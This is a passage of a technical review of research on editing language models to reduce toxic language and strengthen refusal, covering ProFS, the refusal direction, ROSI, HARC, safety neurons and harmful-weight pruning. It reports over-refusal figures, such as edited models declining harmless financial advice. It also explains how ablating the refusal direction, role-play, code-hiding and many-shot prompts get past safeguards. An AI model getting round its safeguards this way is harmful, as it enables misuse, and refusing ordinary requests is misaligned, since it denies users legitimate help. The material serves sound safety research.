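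| 3 | (10, 0) | (14, 3) | (4, 3) | (0, 3) |

The average of the non-toxic vectors is (10, 0), so μ points along the first dimension. The raw differences are also longest in roughly that direction, and a decomposition of them would give *v*₁ ≈ (0.98, 0.22). Removing it would mostly remove the model's grasp of common words. After the mean direction has gone, only the second dimension is left, and *v*₁ = (0, 1). (With two dimensions the decomposition has no choice at this point. In GPT-2 it has 1,023 dimensions left to choose from.) The projection matrices are:

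P_toxic = [[0, 0], [0, 1]] and *I* − P_toxic = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

Now suppose the layer has two neurons. Neuron A has the value vector (2, 3), so it promotes offensive words. Neuron B has (3, −1), so it seems to oppose them. If their activations are 0.5 and −0.2, the layer writes:

0.5 × (2, 3) − 0.2 × (3, −1) = (0.4, 1.7)

Deleting neuron A would leave an offensive component of 0.2 from neuron B's negative activation. The ProFS edit changes the value vectors to (2, 0) and (3, 0), so the layer writes (0.4, 0). No activations can bring the offensive component back, so multiplying a few keys by ten, as Lee and colleagues did to undo DPO, could not restore it in this layer. But the attention heads and the unedited layers could still write in that direction.

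### How much toxicity ProFS removes

Uppaal and colleagues tested five models on the same 1,199 openings that Lee and colleagues used, and scored the continuations with Detoxify. They used 2,000 pairs for DPO and 500 for ProFS. Mistral-SFT is Mistral 7B trained further on example conversations, and OPT and GPT-J are older open models with 6 to 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Toxicity: unedited | DPO | ProFS | Perplexity: unedited | DPO | ProFS |
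|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.0 | 36.4 | 26.8 | 29.7 | 29.9 | 32.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5 | 36.4 | 30.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 33.5 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.5 | 45.3 | 43.5 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.3 | 43.7 | 37.4 | 13.2 | 14.0 | 14.5 |

ProFS reduced toxicity in all five models and beat DPO in four. Toxicity fell by 44% in GPT-2 but only 6% in OPT. Perplexity rose by about 9% in GPT-2, a larger increase than with DPO. The larger models' average scores on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, but some individual scores fell. Mistral 7B, for example, dropped from 74.0 to 71.0 on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

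ProFS is also faster than DPO, taking 16 seconds rather than 187 with 500 pairs on one graphics card. With only 50 pairs, it reduced GPT-2's toxicity to 30.6, compared with 47.4 for DPO.

DPO seems to benefit from much more data, which makes its comparison with ProFS less one-sided than it looks in the table. Yang and colleagues trained DPO on all 24,576 pairs and cut GPT-2's Detoxify score by 61%, more than ProFS did in Uppaal and colleagues' tests. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the unedited GPT-2 scored 0.545 in one study and 0.480 in the other with the same prompts and classifier, so the procedures must have differed. It still seems fairer to conclude that ProFS is better when data is scarce than that it is better in general.

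Other ways of reducing toxicity were also competitive on GPT-2. DExperts, which uses additional models to adjust each word choice as the main model writes, got toxicity down to 13.9, but it made the text noticeably less fluent. Toxification Reversal, a form of activation steering that runs the model twice, reached 27.9. (Researchers have also edited weights with negated task vectors, which subtract the changes that training on toxic text would cause.)

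Duan and colleagues later ran ProFS and DPO on newer models, again with 500 and 2,000 pairs. ProFS did better than DPO on two Qwen3 models and Gemma 2 9B, but slightly worse on Llama 3.1 8B, where it reduced the toxicity score from 0.427 to 0.296 and DPO reduced it to 0.275. The Llama model's perplexity rose from 9.7 to 11.6. Although Duan and colleagues were promoting a rival method, their results broadly agree with the earlier finding that ProFS works on many models but reduces fluency by varying amounts.

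### Why wrong labels hurt DPO and not ProFS

People often disagree about which text is offensive, so preference data tends to contain mistakes. To test the effect, Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels in some of the 500 preference pairs used for GPT-2. With half of the labels wrong, DPO left toxicity at 51.4, above the unedited model's 48.0. ProFS still brought it down to 28.2, compared with 26.8 when all the labels were right.

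Swapping the labels of a pair doesn't change the directions *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, because they depend only on the matrix *T*ᵀ*T*, which is the sum of *t*ᵢ*t*ᵢᵀ over all the rows *t*ᵢ of *T*. The swap turns the pair's row *t*ᵢ into −*t*ᵢ, and (−*t*ᵢ)(−*t*ᵢ)ᵀ = *t*ᵢ*t*ᵢᵀ, so the sum stays the same. In the worked example, swapping the labels of pair 2 turns its row from (0, 2) into (0, −2). The sum of squares along the second dimension is still 4 + 4 + 9 = 17, and *v*₁ still points along that dimension.

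DPO has no such protection because its updates behave more like averages. In the example, the average difference along the second dimension is (2 + 2 + 3)/3 ≈ 2.3 with correct labels and (2 − 2 + 3)/3 = 1 after the swap. Uppaal and colleagues derived the first DPO update for a simplified model with a single weight matrix. The update adds up signed contributions from each pair, mixing the toxic part with noise and common words. They therefore describe ProFS as a "denoised" version of one DPO step. In GPT-2, a much larger share of the actual first-step updates lay in the ProFS subspace than expected by chance. The overlap grew with the number of pairs and was greater in later layers. This supports the comparison for the start of training, but a full DPO run takes many more steps.

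The proof also assumes that the swaps don't change μ, which ProFS calculates from the texts labelled non-toxic. This is reasonable for GPT-2, where the average toxic and non-toxic vectors point in almost the same direction.

Swapping the labels does not change the ProFS edit, so the method cannot distinguish the offensive end of a direction from the other end. It removes whatever differs most between the two halves of the pairs, in both directions. If the pairs differed mainly in formality, the edit would remove formality, and the error would not be visible in the mathematics. The effect of ProFS on a model therefore depends almost entirely on what the pairs contain.

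### The removed directions are mostly swear words

It's possible to check what the pairs taught ProFS by ranking the vocabulary against each direction, as with the value vectors. These are the results for layer 14 of GPT-2 medium:

| Direction | Tokens it promotes most | Removed? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (μ) | Punctuation, "and", "the", "in" | No |
| *v*₁ | Swear words and sexual insults | Yes |
| *v*₂ | "damn", "really", "kinda", "stupid", "goddamn" and an obscenity | Yes |
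| *v*₃ | "disclaimer", "Opinion", "Statement" | No |
| *v*₄ | "nation", "globalization", "paradigm", "empire" | No |

Nearly all the words that the two removed directions promote are rude. The exceptions, "really" and "kinda", are casual, so the edit may also make the model a little more formal. None of the promoted words relate to weapons, drugs or hacking, which isn't surprising because the toxic half of each pair came from an algorithm that pushed GPT-2 towards the probe direction, whose own top tokens are almost all obscenities.

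The pattern does not hold in every layer. In *GloSS over Toxicity*, an earlier version of their 2026 paper, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that the top direction in GPT-2's first two layers promotes words like "Painter" and "court", which probably reflect the topics of the texts. This may explain why editing layers 1 to 10 raised toxicity from 48.0 to 74.6 in Uppaal and colleagues' tests. In the last layer, the top direction promotes single letters and words like "the". This suggests that the standard edit, which includes the last layer, removes some harmless material there.

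Duan and colleagues' own method, GLOSS, deals with this by collecting directions from every layer and scoring each by the share of its top tokens that appear on a list of bad words. It combines the high scorers into a single subspace and removes that subspace from all the edited layers. On Llama 3.1 8B, the toxicity score was 0.245 after GLOSS and 0.296 after ProFS. Removing a random subspace of the same size barely changed toxicity, so the choice of directions matters. GLOSS uses the bad-word list to select toxic directions explicitly, while ProFS selects them implicitly. Duan and colleagues note that other signals could replace the list.

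### What the tests asked the models to do

Every toxicity score in this line of work comes from a model continuing the opening of a sentence. Duan and colleagues, who say they followed Uppaal and colleagues' procedure, scored only the first 10 tokens. After the ProFS edit, GPT-2 continued "Holy" with "School of Medicine, University of California", which counts as a success. The openings are not requests, so the models have nothing to refuse or help with.

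Researchers still use RealToxicityPrompts. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) introduces a method that cuts the toxicity of existing systems by a further 8% to 20% on that benchmark. This result is about offensive continuations, although the paper's title might suggest evidence about safety in general.

In a web article with the same title as their paper, Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025) distinguish "lexical toxicity" from broader concepts such as harmfulness, which they say are "often defined by context rather than keywords". They also tried ProFS with pairs chosen for those broader preferences, so that it removes a different subspace.

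A model can still use offensive words after the edit. After editing Mistral 7B with the toxicity pairs, Uppaal and colleagues asked it for the history of a common swear word. The model gave an etymology and spelled the word out. It also wrote a short piece, on request, about why slurs are hurtful. These are only two examples, but they suggest that the edit mainly changes which words the model uses by default, and that a clear enough request can still elicit the others.

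## What inside a model decides whether it refuses a dangerous request?

The toxicity edits acted on a choice that a model makes again at every word. GPT-2 can write five harmless words and then an insult, and the same opening can lead to abuse on one try and a dull sentence on the next. Refusal depends far more on the request than toxicity does. Before a chat model writes its first word, its activations usually indicate whether it will decline, and a reply that opens with "I'm sorry, but I can't" seldom goes on to give instructions. Chance still plays some part, since Llama 2 eventually answered some of the requests that Nguyen and colleagues put to it 100 times.

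Researchers can study this decision before the model starts its answer because of how chat input is formatted. The software wraps each message in a fixed template, which adds a few tokens after the user's last word to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. These tokens are the same for every request, but the vectors at their positions differ because attention heads have brought in information from the request. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) treats the vector at the token just before the reply as the model's "decision state".

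### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the decision by comparing two lists of requests, one harmful and one harmless. They ran a chat model on both lists, recorded the residual stream *x* at the template tokens, and subtracted one average from the other:

*r* = (average of *x* over harmful requests) − (average of *x* over harmless requests)

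The result is the refusal direction. Each layer and each template token gives a slightly different direction, so researchers try several and keep the one that controls refusal best. Finding it takes little data, and Joad and colleagues used 32 requests of each kind.

As an invented example, suppose the stream has two dimensions. Three harmless requests give (1, 4), (2, 6) and (3, 5), and three harmful ones give (7, 5), (8, 6) and (9, 4). Subtracting the harmless average, (2, 5), from the harmful average, (8, 5), gives *r* = (6, 0). Adding *r* to the second harmless request moves it from (2, 6) to (8, 6), the same point as the second harmful request. The second dimension, which might track the topic, doesn't change.

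Arditi and colleagues tested this on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them largely stop refusing harmful ones. A single direction therefore controls most of the refusal behaviour. This mechanism is much simpler than the one for toxic language, where DPO's effect was spread over more than half of the neurons.

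The refusal direction also comes from different data than the toxic subspace. ProFS learned the toxic subspace from pairs of texts in which one text was abusive, so it picked up swear words. The lists used to find the refusal direction contain only requests, without answers. The direction affects whether the model declines, and the dangerous content of an answer has to come from other weights.

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. The requests on the harmful list are dangerous, unlike those on the harmless list, but the model also refuses them, so subtracting the averages picks up both differences.

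### Recognising harm without refusing

A chat model sometimes answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. These mistakes allow researchers to separate the two explanations, because the model's response does not match the danger of the request.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected four groups of requests without jailbreaks: harmful ones that the model refused, harmless ones that it answered, and its two kinds of mistake, harmful requests answered and harmless requests refused. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the user's text and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing tokens. At each position, they checked whether the activations for each mistake were closer to those for the refused harmful requests or those for the answered harmless ones.

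| Type of mistake | Nearest group at the end of the user's text | Nearest group at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless request, refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

At the first position, the model's representations of requests grouped by whether the requests were harmful. A few tokens later, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. In many cases where the model responded wrongly, it had therefore correctly encoded whether the request was harmful and then acted against that encoding.

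Another possible explanation for the second column is that the model changed its assessment of the request between the two positions, so the later grouping still reflected harmfulness, but wrongly judged. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the first position. It is nearly unrelated to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone aren't enough to tell what each direction represents.

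They therefore changed the question so that the correct response to a harmful request was a word of agreement. In one example prompt, the user wants to make a cake, and the model must answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes its answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No".

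This is good evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment unchanged. "No" is both the correct answer about the cake and a typical word of refusal. When the request is about a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changes that to "No". The direction seems to make refusal words more likely whatever the question is, which would also explain the cake result. When a reader asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "No" or "Certainly", Zhao and colleagues said they expected mixed results, with the model sometimes declining to answer and sometimes still saying something like "No".

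The separation helps explain some jailbreaks. Many of them lower the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays fairly high, so the model complies with a request that it still represents as harmful. Zhao and colleagues used this to build Latent Guard, which ignores the model's reply and classifies each request by the group it falls closest to at the first position. On requests that use persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's classifier. This was one of Latent Guard's best results, and the two were roughly comparable across all the tests. The harmfulness signal also persisted after further training taught models to accept harmful requests.

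Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies more between categories of risk than the refusal direction does. This difference matters to anyone who wants to install refusal for a single category of harm.

### Danger or grammar?

An informal study on an online forum proposes that directions of this kind mostly track grammar. Its author built a direction from 15 pairs of stock phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", and measured where sentences fall along it in nine models. These ranged from a small version of GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B and included base models.

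The test sentences came in 20 matched sets of four. Each set varied whether the topic was dangerous and whether the sentence was an instruction or a statement. One set has "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb", the same instruction about a candle, and a statement about each object.

The author measured each factor's influence with partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after excluding variation due to the other factors. It runs from 0 to 1. Register averaged 0.64 and danger averaged 0.08. Register had a statistically significant effect in all nine models, and danger in five. In 77% of comparisons, the harmless sentence scored higher than the harmful one.

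These numbers apply only loosely to the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues compared requests with other requests, so most of the grammar should cancel in the subtraction. The forum author compared phrases from refusals with phrases from acceptances, which differ in style. The author averaged over all the tokens of a sentence at the middle layer, while the usual method reads one template token at a layer chosen for its effect on refusal. The post does not report testing whether adding this direction makes a model refuse anything. Twenty sets is also a small sample, even with nine models, because every model saw the same 80 sentences.

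A follow-up in the same study is harder to dismiss. The author built another direction from pairs, such as the bomb and candle instructions, that differ in content but not in register. Register still explained far more of the variation along this direction than content did (0.61 against 0.006). Twenty pairs are not many for estimating a direction among thousands of dimensions, but the result gives reason to doubt that any "dangerous minus safe" subtraction isolates danger. Zhao and colleagues' cake test is better evidence on whether a direction captures danger, because there is no obvious reason a purely grammatical direction would change a model's answer about whether baking is harmful.

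### How many directions does refusal need?

Chat models refuse to help with crimes, but they also decline to look at a photo they can't open, say what they had for breakfast, or answer a question that lacks necessary details. Joad and colleagues calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost unrelated. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled the other kinds.

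Joad and colleagues then added each direction while the models answered 200 prompts, half of which deserved a refusal. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model got exactly half of each group wrong. Nearly every direction pushed the refusal rate towards 100% in both groups. In Gemma, for example, the directions for hate speech and for helping with crimes each made the model refuse all 200 prompts. The direction for incomplete questions had the weakest effect and barely changed Qwen's refusal rates.

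The directions differed in how they made the model word its refusals. One made the model stress that it isn't human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and those from safety datasets led to talk of illegality and harm. To find out why, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break an activation vector into a small number of more interpretable features. The directions drew on a shared core of features, plus others specific to a style or subject. So although the 11 directions look different, they act largely as one control for whether the model refuses.

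Turning this control up makes the model refuse more of everything. Over-refusal is hard to correct partly because mistaken refusals have different directions from wanted ones. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama 3.1 8B ordinary tasks on alarming text, such as translating a sentence about making a toxic gas. Refusals of truly harmful requests shared one direction across tasks, but mistaken refusals had a different direction for each task. The average of those directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the shared one. Turning the shared direction down to cure over-refusal would therefore mostly weaken the refusals that developers want to keep.

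Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested how many directions a researcher needs to control refusal. They built subspaces of one, two, three and five directions and checked whether each extra direction gave more control without making the replies incoherent. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough, and adding more helped very little. Several different directions worked about equally well. For refusals that follow an instruction, such as a prompt telling the model to turn down every request, even five directions did not give reliable control.

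The method may partly explain the contrast. Wang and colleagues built the safety subspace from harmful and harmless requests, but the general one from refusing and agreeing replies to harmless questions, so the two subspaces differ in more than the reason for refusing. They also tested only two small models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Still, their result for safety refusals agrees with that of Arditi and colleagues. The evidence so far supports a single effective control for refusing dangerous requests in models of moderate size, but not a single direction for everything that looks like a refusal.

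### Rank-One Safety Injection

If one direction controls refusal, an editor can try to strengthen it permanently. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, did this with a method they call Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI). They calculate the difference of averages from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and choose the layer whose direction produces the most refusals of harmful requests while barely changing the model's predictions on harmless ones. Then they change every matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream:

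W_edited = *W* + α*ŝw̄*ᵀ

Here *ŝ* is the chosen direction scaled to length 1, *w̄* is the average of the rows of *W*, and α sets the strength of the edit. For an input *x*, the edited matrix outputs *Wx* + α(*w̄* · *x*)*ŝ*, where *w̄* · *x* is the average of the numbers in *Wx*. If the original output is (2, 4) and α is 0.2, the edit adds 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 along *ŝ*.

Nothing in this formula checks whether a request is harmful. The average could also be negative for some inputs, and the edit would then push away from refusal. The case for ROSI therefore rests on tests, which Abu Shairah and colleagues ran on nine ordinary chat models. These are the results for five of them, before and after the edit, in percent:

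| Model | Harmful requests refused | Ordinary requests answered | Jailbreak success | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 81.3 → 99.5 | 99.6 → 97.7 | 89.4 → 44.6 | 61.6 → 61.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5 → 92.7 | 99.2 → 95.9 | 18.7 → 7.5 | 46.0 → 45.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 → 99.1 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 14.8 → 1.8 | 68.0 → 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 98.6 → 91.4 | 91.8 → 58.8 | 45.8 → 45.3 |
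| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.0 | 90.7 → 36.7 | 71.8 → 71.9 |

The refusal column covers 550 harmful questions from 11 categories, and the jailbreak column uses WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests. MMLU tests broad knowledge. Most models lost less than half a point on average across six such tests, but the smallest Qwen model lost 4.4 points on one of them, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

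The gains are large for an edit that needs no training, particularly in models that initially had weak refusals. But the stronger Qwen2.5 7B still complied with more than a third of the disguised requests. Abu Shairah and colleagues recommend ROSI only alongside other defences.

The increase in refusals of harmless requests is probably larger than the table suggests. The 512 ordinary requests came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, few of which look dangerous. Over-refusal mostly affects harmless requests that sound alarming, such as the translation tasks that Maskey and colleagues used. Joad and colleagues' steering results also suggest that steering a model along a refusal direction should make it refuse more harmless prompts. Even on Alpaca, the smallest Qwen model went from refusing about 1 request in 70 to about 1 in 12.

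Abu Shairah and colleagues also applied ROSI to the Dolphin models, whose developers trained them to comply with everything. These models had hardly any refusal signal to extract, so the researchers put an instruction to reject harmful requests before the prompts while calculating the direction, then removed it. The edit raised one 8-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on plain harmful requests from 65.8% to 100%. On a set of well-known jailbreaks, which disguise such requests, the same model's attack success rate fell only from 90.3% to 82.3%.

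### Coupling the two signals

ROSI strengthens refusal whether or not the model has recognised any harm. In *HARC* (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to make refusal follow from recognising harm, using the harmfulness and refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues separated. HARC changes the weights by training, so it is not weight editing in the strict sense.

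Chua and colleagues measured the harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B under three kinds of jailbreak. Asking the model to play a character left the harmfulness signal high and suppressed the refusal signal. Rewording the request did the reverse. Hiding the request inside computer code suppressed both. The claim that models recognise the harm in jailbreaks but fail to act on it therefore held for only one of the three kinds at the point where the model had finished reading.

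They also found that the harmfulness signal often came back within the first 32 tokens of a harmful reply. The refusal signal also came back, but too late to change the reply. Whether the model would comply had mostly been determined while it read the request.

HARC therefore trains the model so that the two signals rise together, both when it reads a request and when it writes a reply. Let *p*_harm be the cosine similarity between the stream and the harmfulness direction at the end of the user's text, and *p*_ref the similarity with the refusal direction at the template token. For harmful requests, the training minimises:

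max(0, *m* − *p*_harm) + max(0, *m* − *p*_ref)

The constant *m* is the target level for both signals on harmful requests. If *m* were 0.5 and a harmful request gave *p*_harm = 0.6 and *p*_ref = 0.1, the first term would be zero and the second 0.4, so training would raise only the refusal signal. For harmless requests, training penalises any positive value of either signal. Other terms train the model to write explicit refusals and to keep its answers to harmless requests close to its original answers.

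Chua and colleagues compared HARC with other methods on four kinds of jailbreak. RepBend is an earlier method that also trains on internal representations. Over-refusal here is the share of alarming-sounding but harmless questions in XSTest that the model declined, and ability is the average of five general tests. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Attack success rate | Over-refusal | Ability |
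|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 10.9% | 0.668 |
| DPO | 6.7% | 48.8% | 0.645 |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 0.551 |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 0.670 |
| HARC and DPO | 1.5% | 10.0% | 0.660 |

DPO and RepBend stopped slightly more attacks than HARC, but they made the model refuse about half or more of the harmless questions. HARC refused fewer of them than the original model, and on a second over-refusal test it was about level with the original (8.1% against 7.4%). In Qwen2.5 7B, HARC cut the average attack success rate from 63.2% to 13.3%, again with less over-refusal. Adding DPO to HARC in that model raised the rate to 26.0%, so the best combination for Llama is not the best for every model.

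The comparison suggests that tying refusal to recognised harm works better than raising refusal in general. However, requests hidden in code still succeeded 29.0% of the time on Llama, down from 35.0%, because the model showed little of either signal, so the training had almost nothing to couple. Chua and colleagues did not test attackers who know how HARC works, and they found that anyone with the model's weights can undo it with a little further training.

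## Do toxic language and harmful compliance share an internal mechanism?

The refusal direction largely controls whether a chat model answers a dangerous request, but other parts of the network produce the answer. Those parts might overlap with the neurons that promote insults. The model learns to write both kinds of text during pre-training, and developers later train it to avoid both. If the overlap is large, an edit that reduces one behaviour should also reduce the other, and researchers could test edits on whichever behaviour is easier to measure.

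For safety editing, two behaviours share a mechanism if disabling the parts of the model that one depends on also weakens the other, and does so more than disabling the same number of parts at random. Activating the same neurons isn't enough, since almost any English text activates the neurons that promote commas.

### The neurons that safety training changes

Lee and colleagues had studied only toxicity, and only in GPT-2. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for the neurons responsible for the effects of safety training in general. They trained the base versions of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B to follow instructions, using about 110,000 chatbot conversations for each. They then ran DPO on about 42,500 pairs of replies, one more harmful than the other. This gave them an instruction-tuned and a safety-trained version of each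 model.

The training adjusted only a scaling factor on each neuron's activation and left the value vectors alone. A given neuron therefore promotes the same words in both versions, and only the strength of its activation can differ. Chen and colleagues ran both versions on the same replies, about 40,000 tokens in total, and gave each neuron a change score:

change score = √(average over tokens of (*a*_before − *a*_after)²)

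Here *a*_before and *a*_after are the neuron's activations in the two versions at the same token. If the differences at three tokens were 0, 0.4 and −0.3, the score would be √(0.25/3) ≈ 0.29. In Llama 2, only 876 of about 341,000 neurons scored above 0.1.

A high score shows only that a neuron changed. To test whether the changed neurons cause safer replies, Chen and colleagues copied the activations of the chosen neurons from the safety-trained version into the instruction-tuned version as it wrote. They did this at every token, running the safety-trained version on the text so far before the instruction-tuned version picked the next token. A separate model, trained to rate how unsafe a reply is, scored the replies.

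They borrowed from the 20,000 neurons with the highest change scores, which they had picked using one set of requests designed to provoke unsafe replies. The table gives the share of DPO's improvement that this restored, calculated from their scores on four other such sets.

| Model | Neurons borrowed | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailbreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.7% | 102% | 104% | 81% | 80% |
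| Mistral 7B | 4.4% | 97% | 87% | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma 7B | 2.9% | 81% | 67% | 71% | 77% |

Chen and colleagues say that about 5% of the neurons restore 90% of safety. That figure is somewhat generous if one counts only the safety that DPO added, but the neurons clearly also work on requests that were not used to select them. The same procedure with 20,000 random neurons had no effect. Using the selected neurons also made the base models' replies safer, so they conclude that these neurons exist before safety training, which then makes use of them.

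### Food, conjunctions and closing brackets

Chen and colleagues then ranked the vocabulary against the value vectors of the top neurons in Llama 2, as Lee and colleagues had done for GPT-2. One neuron promotes food-related words, another "and", "this" and "with", and another closing brackets. They found no safety-related content in any of the lists, whereas the neurons closest to the toxicity probe in GPT-2 promote obscenities.

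This is the main evidence for different mechanisms. It also matters for toxicity edits such as GLOSS, which use a list of bad words to find their target. If the neurons that keep a model from helping with dangerous requests promote brackets and conjunctions, such a list won't find them.

However, the two studies chose their neurons differently. Lee and colleagues picked the value vectors most similar to a probe trained on abusive comments, which more or less guarantees a list of abusive words. Chen and colleagues picked the neurons that changed most. Yang and colleagues found that DPO against toxicity also works mainly through small shifts in many neurons. Picking the neurons that changed most in a model trained only against offensive wording might therefore also turn up neurons linked to brackets and conjunctions. Chen and colleagues did not try this, so the difference in vocabulary is weaker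 evidence than it first appears. They also say that they identified which neurons affect safety but not how.

The neurons aren't specific to safety either. When Chen and colleagues ran DPO on pairs that rewarded helpfulness, the same search found many of the same neurons, while training for reasoning or information extraction changed a rather different set. They then replaced the safety-trained models' activations with those from the helpfulness-trained models in about 15,000 neurons that mattered for both safety and helpfulness. Llama 2 became more helpful, and its unsafety score rose by 9.7 points, about as much as safety training had lowered it on the same set of requests.

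Safety and helpfulness thus share neurons but need them at different strengths. The same could be true of toxic language and harmful compliance. Even if both depend on the same neurons, an edit that sets those neurons correctly for one could leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

### Deleting the weights that write harmful answers

The best evidence for shared parts comes from Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. Their target was the ability to write a harmful answer at all, whether or not the model would normally refuse. They used three chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. For each one, they collected answers to 412 AdvBench requests from a jailbroken copy of the same model, and then estimated how much every single weight *W* contributes to writing those answers:

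*L* = −log *p*(answer | request)

score(*W*) = average over the answers of *W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*

*L* is the loss, which is high when the model gives the harmful answer a low probability. Setting a weight to zero changes it by −*W*, so the loss changes by roughly −*W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*, which is minus the score. If *W* is 0.5 and ∂*L*/∂*W* is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so deleting the weight raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer about 10% less probable. The best weights to delete are therefore those with the most negative scores. Deleting a weight with a positive score would help an attacker by making the harmful answer more probable.

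Many of the weights that help to write a harmful answer also help to write everything else. To protect those, Orgad and colleagues repeated the calculation on 412 ordinary Alpaca instructions and their answers. This time they ignored the sign, since a weight with a large effect in either direction is worth keeping. They deleted only what remained after subtracting one list from the other:

deleted weights = (top *q* for harmful answers) − (top *p* for ordinary answers)

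In Llama, the candidate weights were 0.004% of the total (*q*) and the protected weights were 0.07% (*p*). Across the three models, Orgad and colleagues set about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters to zero, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Most of Llama's candidates must therefore have been protected, which suggests that writing a harmful answer mostly uses the same weights as writing any other answer, plus a few that matter more for harm.

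Refusals would hide the effect of such an edit, so Orgad and colleagues tested it under jailbreaks. In the hardest condition, they disabled the model's refusals by deleting a different set of weights and began each reply with the opening words of a compliant answer. A StrongREJECT classifier then scored the harmfulness of the reply from 0 to 1. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness they found when the model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell by no more than 5 or 10 percentage points.

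| Model | Harmfulness before | Reduction, losing up to 5 points | Reduction, losing up to 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 82.3% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.64 | 95.2% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.66 | 90.8% | 91.8% |

The edit reduced harmfulness less in another test by Orgad and colleagues, which used 150 prompts and the same two jailbreaks together. Llama's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35, and the edited Qwen2.5 32B still scored 0.46. Llama also stayed vulnerable to prompts that open with a long series of invented exchanges in which the assistant complies. The edit made no improvement with 16 exchanges, and with 256 it lowered the score from 0.425 to 0.239. Deleting random weights, matched for number and size, had almost no effect on harmfulness, so even these partial reductions depend on which weights are deleted.

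When its refusals are also disabled, an edited model often answers a harmful request with gibberish, such as the same letter over and over.

Editing moderately reduced the models' ordinary abilities. TriviaQA accuracy fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in Qwen2.5 14B, and instruction following declined most. The edited models also became more cautious. When Orgad and colleagues asked for harmless financial advice, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. Qwen2.5 14B kept answering but apologised first in 73.0% of cases.

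### Weights that several kinds of harm have in common

Orgad and colleagues then repeated the search with one kind of harmful request at a time and tested the edited model on another kind. They first removed any request that fit both kinds. For example, when the test was about privacy, they did not count a request for malware that steals personal data as malware.

Deleting the weights found from malware requests substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. Nearly every other pairing of harms gave a similar result. The weights for different harms overlapped considerably with one another but hardly at all with the weights that mattered most for answering trivia questions. The method can't isolate every ability. When Orgad and colleagues tried to delete the weights behind factual knowledge, the models lost factual knowledge and harmful answers at about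 the same rate.

Malware and hate speech have little in common as text. If the same small set of weights helps a model write both, the obvious conclusion is that the network has a general component for producing objectionable content, including toxic language.

In Orgad and colleagues' tests, the transfer from malware to hate speech shows only that different kinds of harmful compliance share weights. The models wrote the hate speech on request, which makes it harmful compliance with offensive content. The tests did not measure unrequested abuse, so they don't show whether it depends on the same weights.

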